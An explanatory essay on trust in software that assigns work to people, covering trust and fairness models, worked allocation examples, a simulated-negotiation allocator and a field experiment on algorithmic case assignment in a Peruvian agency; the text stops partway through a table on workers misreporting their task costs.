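# Trust in machine coordinators that allocate work to people

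## What a machine coordinator does, and what it means to trust one

A machine coordinator is a system that decides which person does which task. Its output is an allocation, a complete assignment of a set of tasks to the members of a team. At the start of a warehouse shift, for instance, a worker's handheld scanner shows her a pick list of goods to fetch, with their shelf locations and quantities. Software, rather than a supervisor, produced this list by dividing the open orders among the people on shift.

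She can check whether the goods are on the shelves, whether the route doubles back, how heavy the boxes are and how long the round takes. She cannot see her colleagues' lists or the record the system keeps of her speed. She also cannot see whether her employer set the software to even out the rounds or to get as many parcels as possible onto the noon lorry. If she suspects that the lighter lists always go to someone else, she has little evidence beyond break-room talk.

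Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, include this gap in their mathematical model of task allocation. Each task has a cost for each person, a number representing the time, effort or dislike it involves for them. Person *i* knows their own costs, *C<sub>i</sub>*, but has only a noisy estimate, *C<sub>ij</sub>*, of colleague *j*'s costs for the same tasks, and a noisy idea of how an allocation affects the team's overall performance. A worker who correctly thinks her list is long can therefore still be wrong that a better division existed. Even with full information, nobody could check every possible allocation for a real shift by hand, because *n* people and *m* tasks allow *n<sup>m</sup>* allocations, which is already 32 for two people and five tasks.

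A coordinator differs from an adviser, such as a navigation app that proposes a route and leaves the user to decide. It also differs from a tool, which does what its user directs, such as a spreadsheet in which a shift leader types names against tasks. The same program can fall into different categories depending on how an organisation uses it. Rostering software is an adviser if it drafts next month's shifts for a ward manager to rework, but a coordinator if the hospital publishes the drafts unchanged. A nurse who receives the roster may be unable to tell which happened.

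The distinction limits how far existing research applies to machine coordinators. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) observes that work on trust in automation has concentrated on settings where the machine advises and a person still makes the decisions. People can usually ignore advice they dislike, but a worker who dislikes an allocation has to do the task anyway, argue, or refuse and take the consequences.

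Warehouses are the clearest example of machine coordination, and researchers ran a field experiment on machine-assigned picking at one belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. Hospitals assign nurses to wards and shifts, and Zahedi and colleagues cite work on this problem from as early as 1972. Courier platforms match riders to deliveries, and office software routes support requests or case files to staff. The newest setting is the shop run by an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step work by itself. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent hired two workers, whom the company Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that early mistakes included problems with employee schedules. People have much longer to object in some of these settings than in others. A nurse may see her roster weeks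 ahead, while a courier may have seconds to respond to an offer.

### Trust, acceptance and compliance

To trust a coordinator is to be willing to depend on its decision when that decision could harm you and you cannot fully check it. A worker who could inspect every alternative, or who had nothing to lose from a bad assignment, would not need to trust the coordinator.

This definition derives from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied this literature to machines, defines trust slightly differently, as the attitude that an agent, human or machine,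 will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

Whether trust is defined as a willingness or an attitude affects what an experiment measures. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, with factors such as workload and the person's confidence in their own skill coming between them. *Trust Us*, a conceptual paper that compares the two definitions, connects them in one step, in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive and arrives at trust as an intention. A warehouse worker might think well of the software and let it choose her rounds all year, yet refuse to let it schedule her holidays. Her opinion of it is the same in both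 cases, but with holidays she risks losing a family trip rather than twenty minutes.

Trust in a coordinator should be calibrated, meaning that it should match how reliable the coordinator is at the task in question. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their historical example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues apply the same requirement to teams of people and artificial agents, although they model trust as a belief about the teammate's trustworthiness.

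Well-calibrated trust can also differ between the parts of a system, which Lee and See call "functional specificity", and follow changes in the system's capability from one moment to the next, which they call "temporal specificity". A picker with well-calibrated trust might depend on the software for the order of the shelves but doubt its estimate of how long a round takes. She might doubt the estimate more in the week after a stock move, when the shelf records are out of date.

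Workers can also comply with an allocation without accepting it, that is, carry it out without judging it reasonable. A nurse who thinks her third Saturday night in a row is a mistake may still work it because the ward cannot go unstaffed and her contract requires it. Mayer and colleagues describe the same thing between coworkers, who can cooperate without trust because of control mechanisms or a lack of alternatives. An employer who sees staff carry out 98 percent of allocations therefore learns very little about whether they think the allocations are reasonable.

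People can also accept an allocation without good reason. A new clerk may judge every batch of case files reasonable because the screen looks orderly and his colleagues do not complain, although he has never compared his batch with anyone else's. The allocation may be good, but he would have judged it reasonable even if it were not.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed the many qualities that earlier writers had said lead to trust, and reduced them to three. Ability is the set of skills that makes the trusted party effective in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much that party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit to itself. Integrity is the party's adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable, so a party that consistently puts profit above everything else has integrity only if the truster accepts that principle.

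Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a would-be mentor is very able and has a reputation for honesty but has no particular attachment to the junior employee, who may therefore hesitate to tell him about a mistake. A well-meaning mentor who does not understand the organisation could do real damage. Trust also depends on the truster's own propensity to trust, which matters most before they have any information about the other party. Mayer and colleagues predict that integrity will matter a lot early in a relationship, since people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence will matter more as the truster gains direct experience of the other party.

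Two of the same researchers ran a workplace test, *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999), which followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months. In a nine-month quasi-experiment, a comparison without full random assignment, introducing an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable raised that trust. Perceived ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the effect. The study measured trust in managers rather than in the system, and the system appraised work but did not allocate it. Still, the result makes it plausible that a coordinator can change how much workers trust the management behind it.

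The model may not fit a machine. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition, and a rostering program does not obviously qualify. Lee and See avoid this problem by matching each ground for trust to something a person can learn about automation.

| Ground for trust in Mayer and colleagues | Counterpart in Lee and See | What a warehouse worker might ask |
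|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | Are the goods where the list has them? |
| Integrity | Process: how its algorithms work, and whether they suit the situation | Does the same rule apply to everyone on the shift? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people use it as they intended | Did anyone who set this up care about my back? |

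The last row fits coordinators badly because Lee and See were writing mainly about operators, such as pilots, whose automation is meant to serve their own goals. A picker does not operate the system that directs her. Her employer chose its goals, and software built to cut labour costs can work as its designers intended and still harm her. Judging a coordinator's benevolence therefore largely means judging the organisation that configured it.

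### Distributive and procedural fairness

Distributive fairness is the fairness of who gets what. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how the decision was made, which depends on whether the same rule applied to everyone, whether the information used was accurate, and whether the people affected had a say.

Even distributive fairness has no single measure. Suppose two nurses, Amal and Ruth, must cover six night shifts. Each night is a burden of 2 units for Amal and 5 for Ruth, who drives an hour each way. Three nights each is equal by count, but Amal's burden is 6 and Ruth's is 15. Giving Amal four nights and Ruth two changes the burdens to 8 and 10 and lowers the total from 21 to 18, but Amal can fairly point out that she now works twice as many nights as Ruth. Zahedi and colleagues use a narrower notion, in which an allocation is fair if each individual views it as fair to them, and they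 set aside fairness to the group as a whole.

An allocation can have one kind of fairness without the other. If the hospital drew lots for the nights, both nurses might call the procedure fair even though Ruth drew five of the six. If it divided the burden of the nights equally but estimated that burden from medical records that neither nurse had agreed to share, the outcome might satisfy them but the method would not.

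Fairness affects trust through integrity, since Mayer and colleagues list a strong sense of justice among the reasons people judge someone to have integrity. Lee and See cite a finding from 2000 that trust in a supervisor depends on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in an organisation depends on perceived support and justice. A coordinator does a supervisor's job on an organisation's behalf, so workers may well judge it by both standards.

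### How much authority a coordinator can hold

Machine coordinators differ in how much authority they have over an allocation. A system with the least authority is only an adviser. It ranks three nurses for a vacant Saturday night shift, and the ward manager calls whichever she likes. A system with more authority fills the shift itself, and its roster takes effect unless the manager changes it by Friday. In a stronger arrangement, the roster takes effect at once, but the nurse may override it on her own authority, perhaps by swapping with a colleague. Under a stricter arrangement, she can only appeal, which means asking someone with the power to change the allocation to review it. A system with the most authority decides, and nobody reviews the result.

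A system may sit higher on this range in practice than it does under the organisation's rules. For example, a manager who can change any allocation but has to approve four hundred in a morning will probably change very few.

Wheeler and colleagues divide delegation to an AI agent into execution (how much of the task it performs), collaboration (how far people stay involved), leadership (how much it directs the activity) and authority (whether people must approve, or can review or override, what it does). A machine coordinator is unusual because it directs almost all of the activity but leaves the work itself, such as lifting or nursing, to people. It can have any level of authority.

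In their survey, conducted between April and July 2026, 289 US adults rated how much leadership they would want an AI to have in nine hypothetical scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The mean rating was 2.65, between "a little" and "a moderate amount", on a scale from 1 (the AI should not lead a human-AI team at all) to 5 (it should lead entirely). Mean trust, also on a five-point scale, was 3.02 for an AI agent alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human-AI team.

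The respondents were, if anything, favourable to AI. All had used it before, 61.9 percent had a positive or very positive attitude to it, and the team recruited some of them through its own networks. A larger problem is that no scenario had an AI assigning work to people. In the five workplace scenarios, the respondent would hand a task to the AI: expense claims, job applications, the screening of job applicants, security monitoring or messages about personnel matters. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", with the AI doing much of the work and a human keeping the final say. Yet only 8.8 percent of the codable written answers explicitly asked for oversight or control. That figure may understate how many respondents wanted it, since the question was about how the AI should perform the task, but the conclusion still rests more on quotations than on counts.

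Two opinion polls asked directly about AI allocating work. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults, reached by random dialling, whether they would be willing to have a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned their tasks and schedules. Eighty percent said they would be unwilling and 15 percent said they would be willing, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,126 adult citizens from its online panel and found much weaker resistance, with 31 percent of workers saying they would definitely not let AI assign their daily tasks and set their schedule.

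The figures are not directly comparable. YouGov's 31 percent leaves out those who answered "probably not", and Quinnipiac University asked about an AI supervisor, which may suggest discipline and dismissal as well as assigning tasks. Other answers in the YouGov survey suggest that the wording matters. Far more workers definitely ruled out letting AI decide on layoffs (61 percent) or on their raises and promotions (49 percent) than letting it allocate their work. Answers differed even more by experience with AI. Among workers who use AI tools at least daily, 69 percent would definitely or probably let AI assign their tasks and schedule, compared with 14 percent of those who never use them. A single survey cannot show whether using AI made workers more willing or whether those already comfortable with AI were more likely to start using it.

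## How an allocation is computed

To compute an allocation, a coordinator needs a list of *n* people, a list of *m* tasks and a cost for every pairing of the two. The tasks are indivisible, so each one goes whole to a single person. In the notation of Zahedi and colleagues, person *i*'s cost for task *t* is *C<sub>i</sub>(t)*, and an infinite cost marks a task the person cannot do, such as a forklift job for someone without a licence. A person's load under an allocation *o* is the sum of their costs for the tasks they receive:

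*C<sub>i</sub>(o)* = Σ *C<sub>i</sub>(t)*, over all tasks *t* that *o* gives to person *i*

Each of the *n<sup>m</sup>* possible allocations also has a team performance cost, *C<sub>n</sub>(o)*, which represents what the organisation wants from the work as a whole. This can be quite different from the sum of the personal loads. In Zahedi and colleagues' example of a chef and a sous-chef dividing the cooking, the performance cost reflects customers' ratings.

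Adding up costs is a convenient simplification. A nurse's third night shift in a row is usually harder than her first, but this formula assigns both the same cost. Mathematical work on dividing chores often assumes that costs add up this way, as *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores with Surplus* (2023) does.

### Eight ways to divide three tasks

Suppose Ana's costs for three tasks are 2, 3 and 4, and Ben's are 4, 5 and 7. There are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 ways to allocate the three tasks between them, few enough to list.

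| Ana's tasks | Ben's tasks | Ana's load | Ben's load | Total cost | Heavier load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A coordinator that minimises the total load gives Ana all three tasks, because she finds each one easier than Ben does, and the total is 9. A coordinator that minimises the heavier of the two loads gives Ana tasks 1 and 3 and Ben task 2. Ana's load is then 6 and Ben's is 5, so the total rises to 11. Researchers call this kind of increase the price of fairness.

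Another approach is to check whether an allocation is envy-free, meaning that nobody would find a colleague's tasks less burdensome than their own. None of the eight allocations is envy-free, because either Ana or Ben always has at least two of the three tasks, and both of them find any two tasks more burdensome than the third.

*Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores* (2021) explains that an envy-free allocation of indivisible tasks may not exist, so researchers have turned to weaker standards. One is envy-freeness up to one chore, which permits envy that would disappear if the envious person dropped one of their tasks. When Ana has tasks 1 and 3, she envies Ben because her load is 6 and would be only 3 with his task. Without task 3, her load would be 2, so she would no longer envy him.

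The maximin share extends the method of sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Ana imagines dividing the tasks into two piles and being left with the worse one. Her best division puts task 3 in one pile and tasks 1 and 2 in the other, so her share is 5. Ben would divide them the same way, and his share is 9. The standard requires that nobody's load exceed their share. The allocation that minimises the heavier load fails this standard because it gives Ana a load of 6. Giving Ana tasks 1 and 2 and Ben task 3 meets it, with loads of 5 and 7, but raises the total to 12.

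### Choosing the objective

Choosing among these objectives is a value judgement. Before Ana or Ben sees a task list, whoever configures the coordinator has to decide whether saving two units of work overall justifies giving Ana all the work. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation would lighten one person's load without adding to someone else's. All eight allocations meet this mild requirement, so it does not narrow the choice.

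In workplace software, the judgement can look like a technical setting. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, can send review requests to team members in rotation or according to how many they have had recently. Huang and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division of Chores with Upgrade Recourse*, point out that such rules count requests rather than effort. A change that takes the person who wrote the surrounding code ten minutes to review could take a newcomer an afternoon, but each review counts as one. In Indian delivery work, according to *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a platform may define a fair assignment as one within a 5 km radius, while its workers have a different view of what is fair.

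The choice of formula can also hide a preference about fairness. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025) compared ways of allocating work to analysts in financial services. In one, a simulated manager maximised efficiency, and in another, the manager gave everyone roughly the same number of tasks. The rest used genetic algorithms, which search for a good allocation by repeatedly altering and recombining candidate allocations. One of these optimised only the likelihood that analysts would complete their tasks, while others also considered which tasks they preferred. The study scored the workforce by multiplying the analysts' completion likelihoods instead of averaging them. A pair of analysts with likelihoods of 0.5 each scores 0.25, whereas a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09, although both pairs average 0.5. Multiplication therefore favours similar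 likelihoods across analysts, even though the score appears to measure only how much work gets done.

If an organisation asks a language model to allocate work, the objective may not be written down. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people and 21 language models to play a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI worker. The manager knew how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project.

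In the first experiment, with 200 people, about 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy. Participants gave more weight to sparing the worker an unpleasant project than to giving them a pleasant one. The other 600 people also learned how much was at stake. For them, the enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy rose from about 3 points at low stakes to about 6 at high stakes.

The language models also put more weight on accuracy as the stakes rose, but most of them shifted much further than people did. Seventeen of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, and 19 gave it less at high stakes. Five never let enjoyment override accuracy at high stakes. The choice was between a person and a machine, so the results do not show how the models would divide work between Ana and Ben. But they suggest that replacing one model with another could change how much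 a worker's dislike of a task counts, without anyone deciding that it should.

### When tasks arrive one at a time

So far, the coordinator has known all three tasks in advance. A support desk has to assign each request before it knows what requests will come later. Huang and Teh report that if those assignments are final, no method can guarantee a result much better than giving every task to one person, as measured by how far someone's load exceeds their maximin share.

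Their solution is to let the coordinator swap tasks later, provided that it replaces each task a person already has only with one they find no more burdensome. Suppose task 3 arrives first, then task 1, then task 2. Simple rotation gives Ana tasks 3 and 2 and Ben task 1, for loads of 7 and 4. This fails envy-freeness up to one chore because, even without task 3, Ana would have a load of 3, while Ben's task would be a load of only 2 for her.

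With swaps, Ana starts with task 3, as before. When task 1 arrives, she keeps it because it adds less to her load, and passes task 3 to Ben. When task 2 arrives, she passes it to Ben. He prefers it to task 3, so he keeps it, and task 3 goes back to Ana as her second task. The loads are now 6 and 5, and Ana's remaining envy would disappear if she dropped task 3.

Huang and Teh prove that this method always achieves envy-freeness up to one chore and, for *n* people, keeps everyone's load within 2 − 1/*n* times their maximin share, which is 1.5 times for two people. No deterministic method that obeys the same swapping rule can guarantee a better multiple without some information about how many tasks are coming. The method only requires knowing which of two tasks a person finds easier. It assumes that nobody has started the tasks it moves, so it would suit a queue of unread code reviews better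 than a warehouse round already under way.

### A simulated negotiation

The AI Task Allocator, which Zahedi and colleagues designed, simulates a negotiation among the team members and proposes the allocation on which that negotiation would end, rather than minimising a single number. The team members themselves do not take part. The system predicts their choices from their costs, which the method assumes are known.

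The coordinator takes part in the simulated negotiation, treating the team performance cost as its own, and makes the first offer. Everyone else accepts or rejects it. If anyone rejects it, the next person in a fixed order offers the allocation with the lowest cost to them among those not yet offered. This continues until everyone accepts an offer or no allocations are left. Each step multiplies everyone's costs by a factor to penalize delay.

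To decide whether to accept an offer, a person has to work out what would happen if they refused. The system finds the answer by backward induction, starting at the last possible offer and working back to the first. The table below applies these rules to Ana and Ben, assuming that the team performance cost is the sum of their loads and that each step multiplies costs by 1.3. The coordinator goes first, then Ana, then Ben.

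| Step | Who offers | Ana's tasks | Ana's load | Ben's load | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 0 | All accept. Refusing would lead to step 3 and cost Ana 7 × 1.3² = 11.83 |
| 2 | Ana | none | 0 | 16 | Ben rejects. Step 3 would cost him 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 |
| 3 | Ben | 2, 3 | 7 | 4 | All accept. Step 4 would cost Ana 6 × 1.3 = 7.8 |
| 4 | Coordinator | 1, 3 | 6 | 5 | All accept. Refusing would lead to step 6 and cost Ana 5 × 1.3² = 8.45 |
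| 5 | Ana | 1 | 2 | 12 | Ben rejects. Step 6 would cost him 7 × 1.3 = 9.1 |
| 6 | Ben | 1, 2 | 5 | 7 | All accept. Refusing would lead to step 8 and cost Ana 3 × 1.3² = 5.07 |
| 7 | Coordinator | 3 | 4 | 9 | Ana rejects. Step 8 would cost her 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 |
| 8 | Ana | 2 | 3 | 11 | Takes effect, as no other allocation is left |

The calculation begins in the bottom row. At step 7, Ana would refuse task 3 because waiting one more step would leave her slightly better off. At step 6, she would accept tasks 1 and 2, because refusing would take her to step 8, where two rounds of delay would make even her load of 3 slightly worse than 5. Continuing up the rows shows that Ana accepts all three tasks at step 1.

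The resulting plan of offers and responses is a subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is whatever remains of the negotiation after a particular series of moves. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, nobody can lower their own cost in any subgame by acting differently while the others keep to their plans. This rules out empty threats. For example, Ben might threaten to reject every offer that gives him any work, but the others can ignore him if, once he receives an offer, accepting it would leave him with a lower cost than rejecting it.

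Listing every allocation soon becomes impossible, so Zahedi and colleagues assume that people consider only some of the alternatives. In their experiments, these are the allocations that move one task to someone else. Each allocation has only *m*(*n* − 1) such alternatives, or 1,900 for 100 tasks and 20 people. This excludes swaps, which require two moves. For example, if Ana has tasks 1 and 3 and Ben has task 2, exchanging tasks 2 and 3 would bring both within their maximin shares, but people are assumed not to consider it.

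### Whether everyone would accept the result

Zahedi and colleagues call an allocation acceptable if everyone would agree to it in the negotiation. This means that each person expects a higher cost from holding out for a later allocation, and that at least one other party would have rejected each earlier offer. An equilibrium offer that everyone accepts meets this description almost by definition. In the example, Ana accepts all three tasks because every outcome that could follow a refusal has a higher cost for her.

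Her agreement depends heavily on the turn order, and just as much on the size of the delay factor. If Ben makes his offers before Ana and nothing else changes, he gets all three tasks and a load of 16. He also gets all three tasks if the original order is kept but the delay factor is 1.2 instead of 1.3. If delay carries no penalty, the last allocation on the list takes effect, so Ana gets task 2 and Ben gets tasks 1 and 3, whichever of them goes first.

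The 2024 paper doesn't specify the order of the team members or the value of the factor. The paper calls it a discount factor, but it would have to be greater than 1, because multiplying costs by a number less than 1 would make delay attractive. An organisation using the system would have to choose both the order and the factor, and a worker could reasonably ask why a colleague came first in the order.

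The Ana and Ben example is tiny and uses the full list of allocations. It shows what the rules permit, but other cases can turn out much more evenly. In a five-project example from the first version by Zahedi and colleagues, the proposed allocation gives two researchers loads of about 0.78 and 0.83, if the rows of the cost table are in the same order as the researchers. The alternative that one of them prefers would lower the total from about 1.61 to 1.41 but leave the other with a load of 1.28. The simulated negotiation produced a fairly even split, with a higher total load than that alternative.

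The mathematical support is also weaker than the paper's word "guarantee" might suggest, because Zahedi and colleagues only sketch their proofs. The first claim, that backward induction finds an equilibrium, is a standard result for finite games in which everyone sees every move. For the second, that the equilibrium is acceptable to all, they argue in a single sentence that an unacceptable allocation could not be the equilibrium. They don't check the conditions in the definition one by one. They also describe the result as Pareto optimal, but any allocation between Ana and Ben would be.

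The model also leaves out workers' ability to refuse tasks, which matters a great deal at work. Workers in the model can reject an offer, but this only prolongs the bargaining, and they must do the tasks they receive. A real Ana might look for another job if she regularly had to do everything. The coordinator can also reject the workers' offers for the sake of the team's performance. "Acceptable to all" therefore means that each party prefers the allocation to the simulated outcome of refusing it, given that all the work has to be done.

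The 2020 version of the paper called the resulting allocation "fair", while the version published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024 calls it "explicable", a term for decisions that match what people expect. The newer word fits better because the procedure can give all the work to either Ana or Ben, depending on who speaks first. It therefore does not ensure distributive fairness, although it may predict what the two would settle for under its rules.

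### Auctions and real negotiations

Centralised systems often treat task allocation as a combinatorial auction, in which people bid on bundles of tasks and the coordinator chooses the combination of bids with the best total. If Ana and Ben bid their true costs, Ana wins every task, just as she does when the coordinator minimises total cost. A contractor would be paid for each task, but an employee on a fixed salary would only get more work, which gives her a good reason to exaggerate her costs next time. Zahedi and colleagues object that existing centralised methods give a dissatisfied person no way to start a discussion. They built their system partly to allow such discussion, and it explains its allocation when someone questions it.

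Ana and Ben could also negotiate the split themselves. They would then have actually consented to any agreement, and they could trade things that aren't in a cost table, such as help with a task next week. But bargaining takes more time and effort as the team grows, and people who know little about each other's costs may have to exchange information repeatedly before they agree. A persuasive colleague may also end up with less work for reasons unrelated to the tasks. The AI Task Allocator avoids the delay and the pressure by simulating the negotiation, but this gives the people involved no chance to correct a cost that the system has wrong.

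## What the coordinator knows about the work and the workers

Zahedi and colleagues assume that the AI Task Allocator starts with a table of every person's true cost for every task and the true performance cost of every allocation. Only the workers have to guess their colleagues' costs. The claim that everyone would accept the resulting allocation depends on the table being correct. In a footnote, Zahedi and colleagues suggest that their method could also handle gaps in the table, because a worker who questions an allocation may reveal preferences that nobody had entered. They leave this to future work and do not consider deception.

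In a real workplace, some costs are missing from the records and others are out of date. Workers may also misreport their own costs, especially once they know what the figures are for.

### Missing and outdated costs

Records mostly contain what an organisation can easily count, such as hours, finished cases and qualifications. A team leader may also know that one clerk writes excellent letters but freezes near a deadline, or that another used to work for the company whose file has just arrived. Soft information is this kind of knowledge about people and tasks, which colleagues or managers have but which is missing from the records.

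Some costs are missing because nobody knows how to put a number on them. For one of their simulations, Zahedi and colleagues borrowed a problem about assigning staff to research projects. The original problem included people's skills, their ability to learn and the social side of working together. They kept only skill, which they converted into time, mainly because they were not confident about how to weight the three factors. An employer who builds a cost table has the same difficulty, and any factor left out gets a weight of zero.

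A worker's dislike of a task is particularly hard to record. Collins and colleagues supplied the worker's expected enjoyment as a number in their experiments, but a real manager would have to ask or guess. The number also described enjoyment relative to another task the worker could be doing, so it would change whenever the alternative did. An hour of code review may be a relief to someone who would otherwise be answering complaints, but it may irritate someone halfway through writing a program.

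The load a task puts on a worker also changes with practice. Suppose that after a month, task 3 is a load of 1 for Ana instead of 4, while her other loads and Ben's stay the same. A coordinator that minimises the heavier total load but still uses the old table would give her tasks 1 and 3, for true totals of 3 for Ana and 5 for Ben. With the new figure, it would give her tasks 2 and 3 and Ben task 1, for totals of 4 each. Timing people at work would catch this change, but not strain that takes no extra time, such as a sore back. Ana also has a reason not to report her progress, because the update adds to her work.

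### A field experiment in Peru

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied what happened when an algorithm took over assignment from managers who had soft information about their staff. The experiment took place in 2023 at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, whose legal analysts handle cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. Each case requires three documents: the charges, a report recommending a decision, and the decision itself. The agency has nine months from notifying a company of the charges, or up to twelve with an extension, before it must drop the case.

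Team leaders had traditionally assigned cases at their own discretion, often unevenly. In the second half of 2023, the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a large backlog. It also worked with a consultant to build an algorithm that would assign cases without the team leaders.

The algorithm first grouped the cases by economic sector and urgency, shuffled them at random and divided them as evenly as possible among each sector's analysts. It then solved a knapsack problem for each analyst, choosing the set of cases with the highest total importance or urgency that fit within the analyst's available time and a separate limit on the number of cases. It put the selected cases on a calendar, with suggested dates for each of the three documents. The algorithm repeated this procedure for 100 random shuffles, and the agency chose the schedule with the most cases due to finish by 31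 December.

The time allowed for a case depended on its sector and complexity but not on who would handle it. The method gave each analyst an individual limit on total working time, but it did not consider how well a particular analyst suited a particular case. Within a sector, the match between analysts and cases was therefore close to random. The algorithm could hardly have matched 34 of the analysts better, because the agency had not yet hired them when it ran the program in June.

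The final sample was 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León randomly divided the analysts within each sector, and 56 received the algorithm's lists, which covered 833 cases. The algorithm had also produced lists for the other 39, but the agency erased these and asked managers to share out the remaining 572 cases themselves.

The second treatment showed analysts the suggested dates, which were not binding. Analysts saw them for 35 percent of the cases that managers assigned. Of the analysts with algorithmic lists, 34 saw dates for all their cases and 22 saw them for half. The table shows how each treatment changed the share of cases completed by the end of the year. The adjusted figures control for case complexity, analysts' experience and caseload, among other things.

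| Treatment | Adjusted effect (standard error) | Effect adjusted only for sector (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm assigns cases instead of managers | −5.0 points (2.6) | −4.3 points (4.5) |
| Analysts see suggested dates | +4.4 points (2.4) | +3.9 points (3.2) |

Across the whole sample, analysts completed about 40 percent of cases on time. Algorithmic assignment lowered timely completion by about 5 percentage points, and suggested dates raised it by about 4. Analysts completed 44.1 percent of cases on time when managers assigned them and 37.8 percent when the algorithm did.

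Both effects are uncertain, because they are statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level and only with the full adjustment. Ferreira and Cermeño León also reassigned the analysts to imaginary groups 1,000 times and found that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the algorithm's about 7 percent of the time. The adjusted estimate is compatible with a loss of anywhere from zero to about 10 points. However, the researchers had registered a prediction before the experiment that the algorithm would increase timely completion, so they were not looking for this result.

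#### Why the managers may have done better

Ferreira and Cermeño León argue that managers matched difficult cases to the people best able to handle them. When managers assigned the work, cases given to analysts with above-median legal experience were 15.3 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases given to other analysts. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points and not statistically significant. The algorithm's disadvantage also came mostly from complex cases, where its rate of timely completion was about 9.5 points lower than the managers', compared with less than 1 point lower for other cases.

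This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The extra loss on complex cases is significant only at the 10 percent level, and a similar test in the paper's appendix found no significant difference. After adjusting for complexity and other factors, experienced analysts also completed no more of their cases on time than others did.

The agency had most analysts' experience on file, so experience is not soft information in this case. A better algorithm could have sent complex cases to experienced analysts without consulting a manager. The soft information that Ferreira and Cermeño León describe includes writing quality and reliability under time pressure, which they could not measure. Managers may well have used this knowledge, but the experiment cannot separate its value from that of a simple rule about experience.

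They also found that the algorithm did not help more in teams where managers distributed cases unequally, though one would expect it to if evening out the work raised morale.

#### Limits of the experiment

The design may have favored the managers. They had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to, so they could have given each one more thought. The agency also cancelled some lists before work began, which reduced the managers' group from 46 lists to 39 but the algorithm's group only from 58 to 56. The agency moved about 6 percent of the original cases to different analysts.

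Ferreira and Cermeño León caution that the results come from one agency during a few months of heavy work and temporary hiring. The algorithm replaced the managers' judgement, and it might have performed better if it had learned from how quickly analysts worked or given managers a draft to change. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite studies of tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India where human discretion also had advantages, but those studies were about choosing which companies to examine, not matching cases to staff.

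The suggested dates are easier to add to an existing system, but their benefit is also uncertain. Among cases that managers assigned, the same analyst was 5.3 percentage points more likely to finish a case on time if the case showed dates. Among cases that the algorithm assigned, the difference was 0.5 points. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that dates work best when managers keep their discretion, but the two effects are not statistically significantly different. Analysts may also have finished cases with dates by neglecting other cases. In the managers' group, analysts with more dated cases did complete more work overall, but the managers had chosen which analysts received those cases.

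Neither treatment had a detectable effect on the size of fines or the rate of appeals. Regulated firms brought these appeals to contest their penalties, so the appeal rate does not measure whether analysts accepted their allocations. The study has no data on analysts' objections.

### When people misreport their costs

The Peruvian agency did not ask analysts how hard they would find each case. Asking would have filled some of the gaps, but analysts would have had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty if they expected that to get them a lighter list.

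A coordinator that minimises the heavier load gives Ana tasks 1 and 3 if she and Ben are both honest. Now suppose Ana reports a cost of 7 for task 3 instead of 4. Ben is honest, and the coordinator believes them both. These are the four allocations with the lowest heavier loads according to the reports:

| Ana's tasks | Ben's tasks | Ana's reported load | Ana's true load | Ben's load | Heavier load as reported |
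|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
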